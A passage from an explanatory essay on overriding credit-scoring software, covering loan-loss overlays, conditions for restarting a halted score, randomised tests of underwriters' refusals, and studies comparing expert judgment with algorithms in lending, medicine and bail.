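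Banks used overlays heavily after 2020, when they faced conditions missing from the data behind their loan-loss models. Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), a survey of 26 banks' annual reports, shows that overlays made up 14% of the money set aside for loan losses in 2020. The share rose to 16% in 2021 and then fell each year to 9% in 2025. At individual banks in 2025, it ranged from −3%, where the overlay reduced the total, to 39%.

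The ECB found no downward trend between 2020 and 2023 in its own sample. Its figure of about a quarter is higher partly because it leaves out loans already in default. The ECB finds it plausible that overlays have lasted, since new risks kept arriving. But it found that a third of banks relied too much on purely subjective judgment, and that some used "umbrella" overlays, which cover many risks without separating them. Nobody can tell when an umbrella overlay should end, because one of its risks will always remain.

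About half of the banks also failed to use the judgment behind the overlay in their other decisions. They set money aside because they expected a group of borrowers to have trouble repaying, but didn't consider this when deciding which loans had become riskier. The invented lender would make the same mistake if it set aside more money for defaults by restaurant workers but kept approving new loans to them as before.

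Supervisors want banks to move lasting adjustments into their models. The EBA (2023), which sets common banking standards for the EU, warned that overlays were becoming an integral part of how banks calculate losses and still involved too much judgment. Bailey (2025), in *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*, a letter from the Bank of England to UK banks, reported that the banks were at different stages of multi-year plans to improve their models and rely less on overlays. Bailey also pressed banks to check that their overlays covered every important risk. Banks had already reduced the overlays they had added for households that might struggle with higher prices and interest rates, because the effects had by then shown up across much of their lending.

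An overlay can stay in place after its original reason has passed if a new reason replaces it. At the banks in the Forvis Mazars survey, overlays began with the pandemic, continued through the war in Ukraine and high inflation, and by 2025 mostly concerned US tariffs and changes to the models. Each reason may have been sound, but a bank that always has an overlay should check whether the overlay is correcting a permanent fault in its model.

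### An overlay for the lender

Suppose that each 40-point fall in the invented lender's score doubles the risk of default, and that a shock has doubled the risk among hotel and restaurant workers at every score. The right overlay then subtracts 40 points from these workers' scores. A restaurant worker who scores 740 drops to 700, has the same risk as anyone else at 700, and still gets automatic approval. If 100 of these workers score from 700 to 739 each month, the overlay sends the underwriters 100 more files a month, while a full halt would send them 8,500.

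The lender could write the overlay like this:

*From 1 April, take 40 points off the score of every applicant who works in a hotel or restaurant, because early defaults in this group have doubled. This ends on 30 September, or when a refitted score comes into use if that is sooner. The head of credit may renew it for three months at a time, with evidence from the previous three months.*

Without an end date, the overlay could easily stay in place after the recovery. The restaurant workers whom the software still approved would repay well, and the lender might take this as proof that its caution was working. It would see little of what it was losing, because applicants who went elsewhere would not show up as defaults. If half of the 100 applicants sent to underwriters each month took a competitor's loan instead of waiting, and each was worth $250 to the lender, the overlay would cost $12,500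 a month.

The lender can avoid this by also recording the score without the overlay. Bailey likewise asks banks to monitor their results before and after adjustments. Suppose the lender makes 1,800 loans to hotel and restaurant workers over six months, and the score predicts 18 early defaults without the overlay and 36 with it. If about 18 of the loans default early, the extra risk has gone and the lender no longer has a reason for the overlay.

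The lender also has to end the overlay when it starts using a refitted score, because the new score may already include the extra risk. If the lender adds occupation to the form and refits the score to recent loans, restaurant workers will lose about 40 points in the new score. If the overlay stayed in place, they would lose another 40, as if their risk had quadrupled rather than doubled.

### Conditions for restarting

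After a full halt, the lender first needs to find out what went wrong. If a credit bureau sent corrupted data for a week, the lender can rescore that week's applications with corrected data. If the share scoring 700 or above returns to its usual 60% and the odd approvals disappear, the old score is probably sound and the lender can start using it again within days. If the data were correct but borrowers' behaviour has changed, the lender needs a new score or at least a new cut-off.

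A new score needs data from the new conditions, which are scarce at first, so the lender can begin by rescaling the old score's risk estimates. If the old score predicted 20 defaults in a group of loans and 60 occurred, the lender can triple the estimated risk at every score and raise the cut-off to match. Sixty defaults are enough to estimate the overall rate to within about a quarter, but far too few to re-estimate the weights on a dozen inputs. This correction works only if the score still ranks applicants properly, so the lender should check that defaults have risen by a similar proportion at high and low scores.

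When enough loans have accumulated to refit the weights, the lender should keep the old weights too. Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, found that the link between unemployment and defaults on US car loans weakened persistently in both the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. A score refitted only to such a period may underestimate how much unemployment raises defaults in an ordinary recession. But Canals-Cerdá found that adding data from the new conditions improves forecasts, so the lender should combine old and new data.

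The next step is a parallel run, in which the software scores every application but underwriters still decide without seeing its results. A credit officer then reads the files where the software's result differs from the underwriter's decision. A few weeks of this should reveal faulty data, installation errors like Knight Capital's and approvals that make no sense. It can't show whether the new score predicts defaults, because the loans are too recent. Bailey warns of the same gap in banks' monitoring of models fitted to recent data.

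The lender therefore has to let the software make some real decisions before it can be sure that the score works. It could start with a random 10% of the 8,500 applications, then move to half. In the table, the lender expects 2% of approved borrowers to default early.

| Software's share | Loans it approves in a month | Early defaults if the score is right | If the risk is 50% higher | If the risk is three times as high |
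|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 60 | 90 | 180 |

At 10%, the lender would easily notice if the risk had tripled, but 18 early defaults instead of 12 could be bad luck, so it needs the larger stage to detect the smaller error. Starting with only the safest applicants would limit losses further, but the lender would learn little about borrowers near the cut-off, where the score's mistakes matter most.

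Each stage takes about four months, one to make the loans and three to see the payments. If the new score works and the average loan earns $250, staying at 10% of full volume gives up $1.35 million a month. If 10% of borrowers would eventually default and the average loan would lose $750, returning to full volume would lose an extra $4.05 million a month. By the halting test, the lender should return to full volume once it puts the chance of such a failure below 25%. The number of missed first payments, which is known after about a month, may be enough to bring its estimate below that.

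The lender will probably have given its staff extra powers during the halt, such as the power for underwriters to approve overrides without a credit officer's signature. These powers should lapse after 30 days unless someone who doesn't use them agrees to renew them. People get used to working without a second signature, and nobody has much reason to ask for it back. When the powers lapse, the ordinary override clause applies again, but the software stays off until the lender has met the conditions for restarting it. If the lender has to renew the same powers three or four times, the unusual conditions have become normal, and it should write them into a new procedure.

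## Measuring whether overrides helped

When an underwriter approves an applicant whom the software refused, repayment is very weak evidence that the override was right, though an underwriter who wants to keep the extra powers from a halt will probably point to such cases. The lender breaks even at a 4% risk of default, so a loan with a 10% risk is a mistake, yet nine in ten such borrowers repay. If half of the underwriter's approvals of this kind carry a 2% risk and half carry 10%, a repayment raises the chance that a given approval was sound only from 50% to 52%, while a default lowers it to 17%.

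The lender therefore has to judge overrides in groups, using what the underwriters wrote down before anyone knew the results.

### What to log

The lender should add the underwriter's estimate of the default probability to the record that its override clause already requires. For the applicant whose employer was closing its plant, the entry might read: "Software: approve, score 720, 2% risk. Underwriter: refuse, plant closes in March, notice attached, 10% risk."

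Underwriters should write down their reason when they override the software, because it is easy to come up with a better-sounding one later. Their own estimate of the probability of default shows what the disagreement is about. An underwriter who refuses a loan after estimating a 10% chance of default thinks the software has misjudged the applicant. One who refuses at 3% agrees that the loan would make money on average, but is applying a stricter cut-off than the lender's.

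The estimate is most useful if the underwriter makes it before seeing the software's answer. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release, then saw an algorithm's prediction and could revise their own. In 36% of cases, the first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's. In 32% of those cases, people made their prediction worse after seeing the algorithm's, which no one could have detected from a log of final answers alone.

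Once the lender knows the outcome, it can score each estimate. A common method is the quadratic score, 1 − (outcome − estimate)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. If an underwriter believes the risk is 30%, answering 30% scores 0.79 on average and answering 0% scores 0.70, so the honest answer scores higher. A simpler score, 1 minus the size of the error, rewards exaggeration, because answering 30% averages 0.58 and answering 0% averages 0.70.

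Whether people outperform an algorithm can depend on which score is used. In an experiment, Noti and Chen showed some participants the algorithm's prediction only when it seemed likely to help. These participants did better than the algorithm on the simpler score (0.62 to about 0.60) but worse on the quadratic score (0.78 to 0.80).

### Loans that nobody made

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. It can therefore see the outcome when an underwriter approves a loan that the software refused, but not when an underwriter refuses one that the software approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Noti and Chen avoided it by using only defendants whom courts had released, so their results don't cover the people judges detained.

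The lender can't find out whether the underwriters' reasons for refusing applicants were informative by assuming that those applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones with the same score. That assumption already implies that the reasons carried no information.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show that missing outcomes can also stop people from learning whether to trust a machine. In the model, a doctor decides which patients need a biopsy, with advice from a machine that may be better or worse than they are. The doctor finds out whether the machine was right, and revises their opinion of it, only if the patient has a biopsy.

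Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, and a doctor doesn't know whether a diagnostic machine is more or less accurate than the doctor is. A better machine would flag 90% of the patients with cancer and 10% of the others, while a worse one would flag 80% and 20%. The machine is the better one, and the doctor follows it, doing biopsies only on the patients it flags. The biopsies confirm 45 cancers and reveal 95 false alarms. A confirmed cancer is only slightly more likely with a better machine, but a false alarm is twice as likely with a worse one, so the doctor loses confidence in the machine. The doctor never checks the 855 healthy patients the machine correctly cleared, who are the best evidence for it.

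The doctor then goes back to their own judgment and orders biopsies for some patients the machine would have cleared. Many of them turn out to be healthy, so the doctor regains confidence in the machine and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the cycle never ends if the condition is rare enough, which with these figures means fewer than about 40% of patients have it.

If the condition is common enough, above about 60% here, the doctor may instead become permanently convinced that the machine is better when it is actually worse. Lending is closer to this case, because making a loan reveals the outcome and most borrowers repay. Even if the software approves too many loans, nearly all of them will look like successes.

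The doctor in the model has no prejudice against machines, so ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, presents the result as an explanation for persistent overriding other than algorithm aversion. But the model assumes that the doctor learns only from biopsies. A doctor who also counted the machine's flags could tell whether they had the better or the worse machine, because the better one would flag about 140 per 1,000 patients and the worse one 230.

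The doctor in the model can also learn the truth about the machine by recording its advice but ignoring it when deciding. This works because the machine can only be one of two known types. A real lender that did the same still wouldn't know whether the loans its underwriters refused would have been repaid, so it has to make some of those loans to find out.

### Approving some disputed loans at random

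Suppose the lender charges more interest on loans for older cars. It earns $750 when one of these borrowers repays and loses $11,750 when one defaults, so it breaks even at a default rate of 6%. Its underwriters refuse many of these loans after the software has approved them. The lender picks 100 of the refused loans at random and makes them anyway. Two years later, 9 have defaulted.

The result is inconclusive, although a default rate of 9% seems to support the underwriters. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a figure, is √(0.09 × 0.91/100), or 2.9 percentage points, so the gap between 9% and 6% is only about one standard error. If the true rate were 6%, a sample of 100 would still have nine or more defaults about one time in seven.

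With about 400 loans, the same gap would be two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Even then, if the true rate were 9%, the gap would reach that threshold only about half the time. To have a four-in-five chance of reaching it, the lender would need about 700 loans.

The lender has to choose the loans at random because underwriters would choose the refusals they were least sure about. The test also depends on underwriters refusing loans as carefully as before when they know the lender may reverse their decisions, and on collections staff not knowing which loans are in the test.

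The 100 loans lost the lender $37,500, and 400 with the same default rate would lose $150,000. But if the true default rate were 3%, each refusal would cost the lender $375. With 1,200 refusals a year, that adds up to $450,000, which the lender would never notice without a test.

The test can also harm borrowers, since those who default can lose their cars and ruin their credit records. The lender can reasonably reply that the borrowers asked for the loans, that its software would have approved them, and that nobody yet knows whether the underwriters are right. If the underwriters are wrong, their refusals harm people too. The lender should exclude applicants when it has strong evidence against them, such as a forged payslip, and should tell borrowers that it runs such tests.

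The lender can also vary the odds of making a loan according to the underwriter's estimate of the risk. For example, it could make half of the loans where the underwriter put the risk near 6%, but only one in 20 where the underwriter put it at 20%. It would then count each loan made in the first group twice and each in the second 20 times. Fewer people would get loans they can't repay, but the estimate for the riskier group would rest on very few cases.

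A court has much less room to randomize release decisions. Randomly releasing defendants who a judge thinks will hurt someone endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

An organisation that can't randomise its decisions may be able to use differences between its reviewers, as the study of bail judges did. Suppose the lender randomly assigns 1,000 files to each of two underwriters. The lenient one approves 900, of which 27 default, and the strict one approves 800, of which 16 default. The lenient underwriter's extra 100 approvals brought 11 extra defaults, so applicants whom only the strict underwriter would refuse default about 11% of the time. That is well above the 4% break-even rate for ordinary car loans, which suggests that the strict underwriter is right to refuse them.

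This method requires files to reach the underwriters as if at random. It also assumes that the strict underwriter refuses everyone the lenient one would refuse, plus some others. If the strict underwriter would approve some nurses whom the lenient one would refuse, the 11% mixes different groups of people. The comparison also fails if the underwriters affect defaults in any way other than approving or refusing, for example if the lenient one asks for larger deposits.

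The 11% estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is about 6.5 points, compared with about 3 if the lender had made 100 such loans at random.

### Cases the model cannot tell apart

The lender may also want to know whether its underwriters notice anything the model misses, even if they don't always use it well. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested this question on doctors deciding whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Hospitals have a standard risk score for this decision, based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

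The doctors were less accurate than a fixed cutoff would have been, but they sent home far fewer of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. They admitted 86% of patients when only about 42% had a bad outcome, so 55% of their decisions were right. If they had admitted only the patients who scored above 7, 79% of their decisions would have been right, but they would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome instead of about 1%.

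The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and worked out what would have happened if each pair had swapped decisions. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, swapping should help as often as it hurts. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping would have made 42 worse off and 2 better off, and made no difference to the rest. The doctors had evidently noticed something else. They may have seen that some patients were taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

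Missing outcomes were a smaller problem here than in lending, because the researchers could see whether patients who had gone home came back. A different specialist also usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment.

Identical pairs are rare when a model uses images or hundreds of facts. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, proposed grouping cases that a chosen set of models can't tell apart. In such a group *S*, every model *f* in the set satisfies

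|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ *α*

where *X* is what the models see, *Y* is the outcome, Cov is covariance (a measure of how far two things vary together) and *α* is a small number. Once you know which group a case is in, the models' predictions tell you almost nothing more about it. If a person's judgment still predicts the outcome within the group, the person is adding something that none of the models can. The researchers prove that a simple formula based on the person's judgment in each group then predicts better than any model in the set, provided *α* is small enough.

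Suppose the software gives 200 applicants the same 5% risk. An underwriter marks 50 of them as worrying, but the lender makes all 200 loans. Six of the 50 default (12%), compared with four of the other 150 (2.7%). Using the underwriter's mark would reduce the average squared error of the predictions by only about 3%. But if these were ordinary car loans, refusing those 50 would have saved the lender $50,000.

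The researchers tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading models and three radiologists. They took the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the truth. Overall, the three radiologists were about as good as the models at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. But in one group of 148 patients (29.6% of the total), every model predicted a collapsed lung for every patient.

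| In this group | Collapsed lungs detected | Other patients correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% |

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they must have picked up something in the images that the models missed, but that doesn't mean they should overrule the models. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't. Radiologist 1 would have corrected 18 false alarms but missed 17 real cases. That is an improvement only if a false alarm does about as much harm as a missed case. A hospital might do better to order another scan when a radiologist disagrees with the models.

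At least two of the radiologists also beat the models on a sizable minority of patients for two of the study's four other conditions. The study had too little data to tell whether this was true for the other two conditions.

Finding out which cases most need a person is harder. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues returned to the bleeding patients and found that, at most risk scores, doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes among patients with the same score. But when they sorted 2,893 patients by all nine facts, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Grouping patients whom simple decision trees couldn't tell apart reduced the number of groups to seven.

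The method assumes that conditions are stable and that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. It also requires outcomes both for cases the person judged favorably and for those the person judged unfavorably, so the lender could use it on refusals only after granting loans to some of those applicants at random.

### People change as they use a system

If a lender tests whether showing underwriters the score improves their decisions, the result may be different a year later because the underwriters adapt. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such adaptation.

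Many trials decide at random, case by case, whether the person sees the algorithm's advice. These trials can give the wrong estimate of the advice's value if people respond to it differently when they see it more often. Suppose an algorithm's score is right 80% of the time, and seeing it on every file eventually makes underwriters 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. Each additional time they follow it, they replace a decision that is right 20% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time, so the habit adds 12 points to their accuracy. In a trial that shows them the score on half of their files, they develop only half of the habit, so the trial misses 6 of those points. If they instead learned to ignore good advice, the trial would make the score look more useful than it is.

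Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of cases. Some people always get the advice, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered dates. Comparing new starters with people who have never had the advice shows its immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with new starters shows the additional effect of habitual use. Comparing people who have just lost the advice with those who never had it shows whether using it has weakened their own skill.

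In a simulation where people came to rely on the algorithm more over time, this design estimated the overall effect better than case-by-case randomisation only when it included at least about 175 people if the habit was strong, or about 3,700 if it was weak. With only 12 underwriters, the hypothetical lender should randomise by file, record the score even when the underwriter can't see it, and repeat the test after a year.

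### Acting on the results

The lender can learn more from its 100 random loans by sorting them by the reason the underwriter logged.

| Reason for wanting to refuse | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer recently cut working hours | 40 | 7 | 17.5% |
| Frequent changes of address | 60 | 2 | 3.3% |

If the true default rate for applicants with reduced hours were 6%, seven or more of 40 loans would default only about 1% of the time. Reduced hours are therefore probably a sound reason for an override, even though the overall result was inconclusive. The lender should add working hours to the application form and, once it has enough answers, to the score. Underwriters should then stop overriding the score because of reduced hours.

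Two defaults in 60 loans don't prove that changes of address are harmless, because a true default rate of 6% would produce two or fewer about 30% of the time. But the underwriters have no evidence for refusing these applicants either, so they should lose the authority to refuse them until they have some. The lender should decide which reasons to compare before it sees the results, because if it compares 20 worthless reasons, one could easily look sound by luck.

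The lender should be slower to judge individual underwriters. If each of the 12 approves ten of these loans against the software's advice, and every loan has a true risk of 6%, there is a 78% chance that at least one underwriter will have two or more defaults. Banks that must track each person's overrides can easily blame someone for bad luck. Judging underwriters by their probability estimates is fairer, because the lender can score those estimates on every loan it makes.

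### Reviewing decisions about rare shocks

The lender can't score halts this way. It may face two serious shocks in 20 years, so it will never have 400 to compare, and it can't sensibly halt its software at random to see what happens. The methods that group similar cases also assume stable conditions, which a shock disrupts.

The lender can review whether the decision was reasonable at the time. Someone who took no part in it should read the log without knowing how things turned out. The reviewer can check which signals the credit officer had, what probability the officer gave to a shock, and whether the choice followed from that probability and the likely losses. If the probability was reasonable, a halt that followed from it was right even if nothing turned out to be wrong. The reviewer can also check how long the halt took after the first alert, who had to approve it, and whether the lender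 had written down its conditions for restarting.

The lender can also score the credit officer's smaller judgments. With ten running totals of early defaults, it expects about three false alarms a year. If the officer records after each alarm how likely it is to be real, the lender will have at least 30 estimates after ten years. Those would show whether the officer treats every alarm as a crisis or dismisses them all, but not how the officer would handle a shock as large as the one in 2007.
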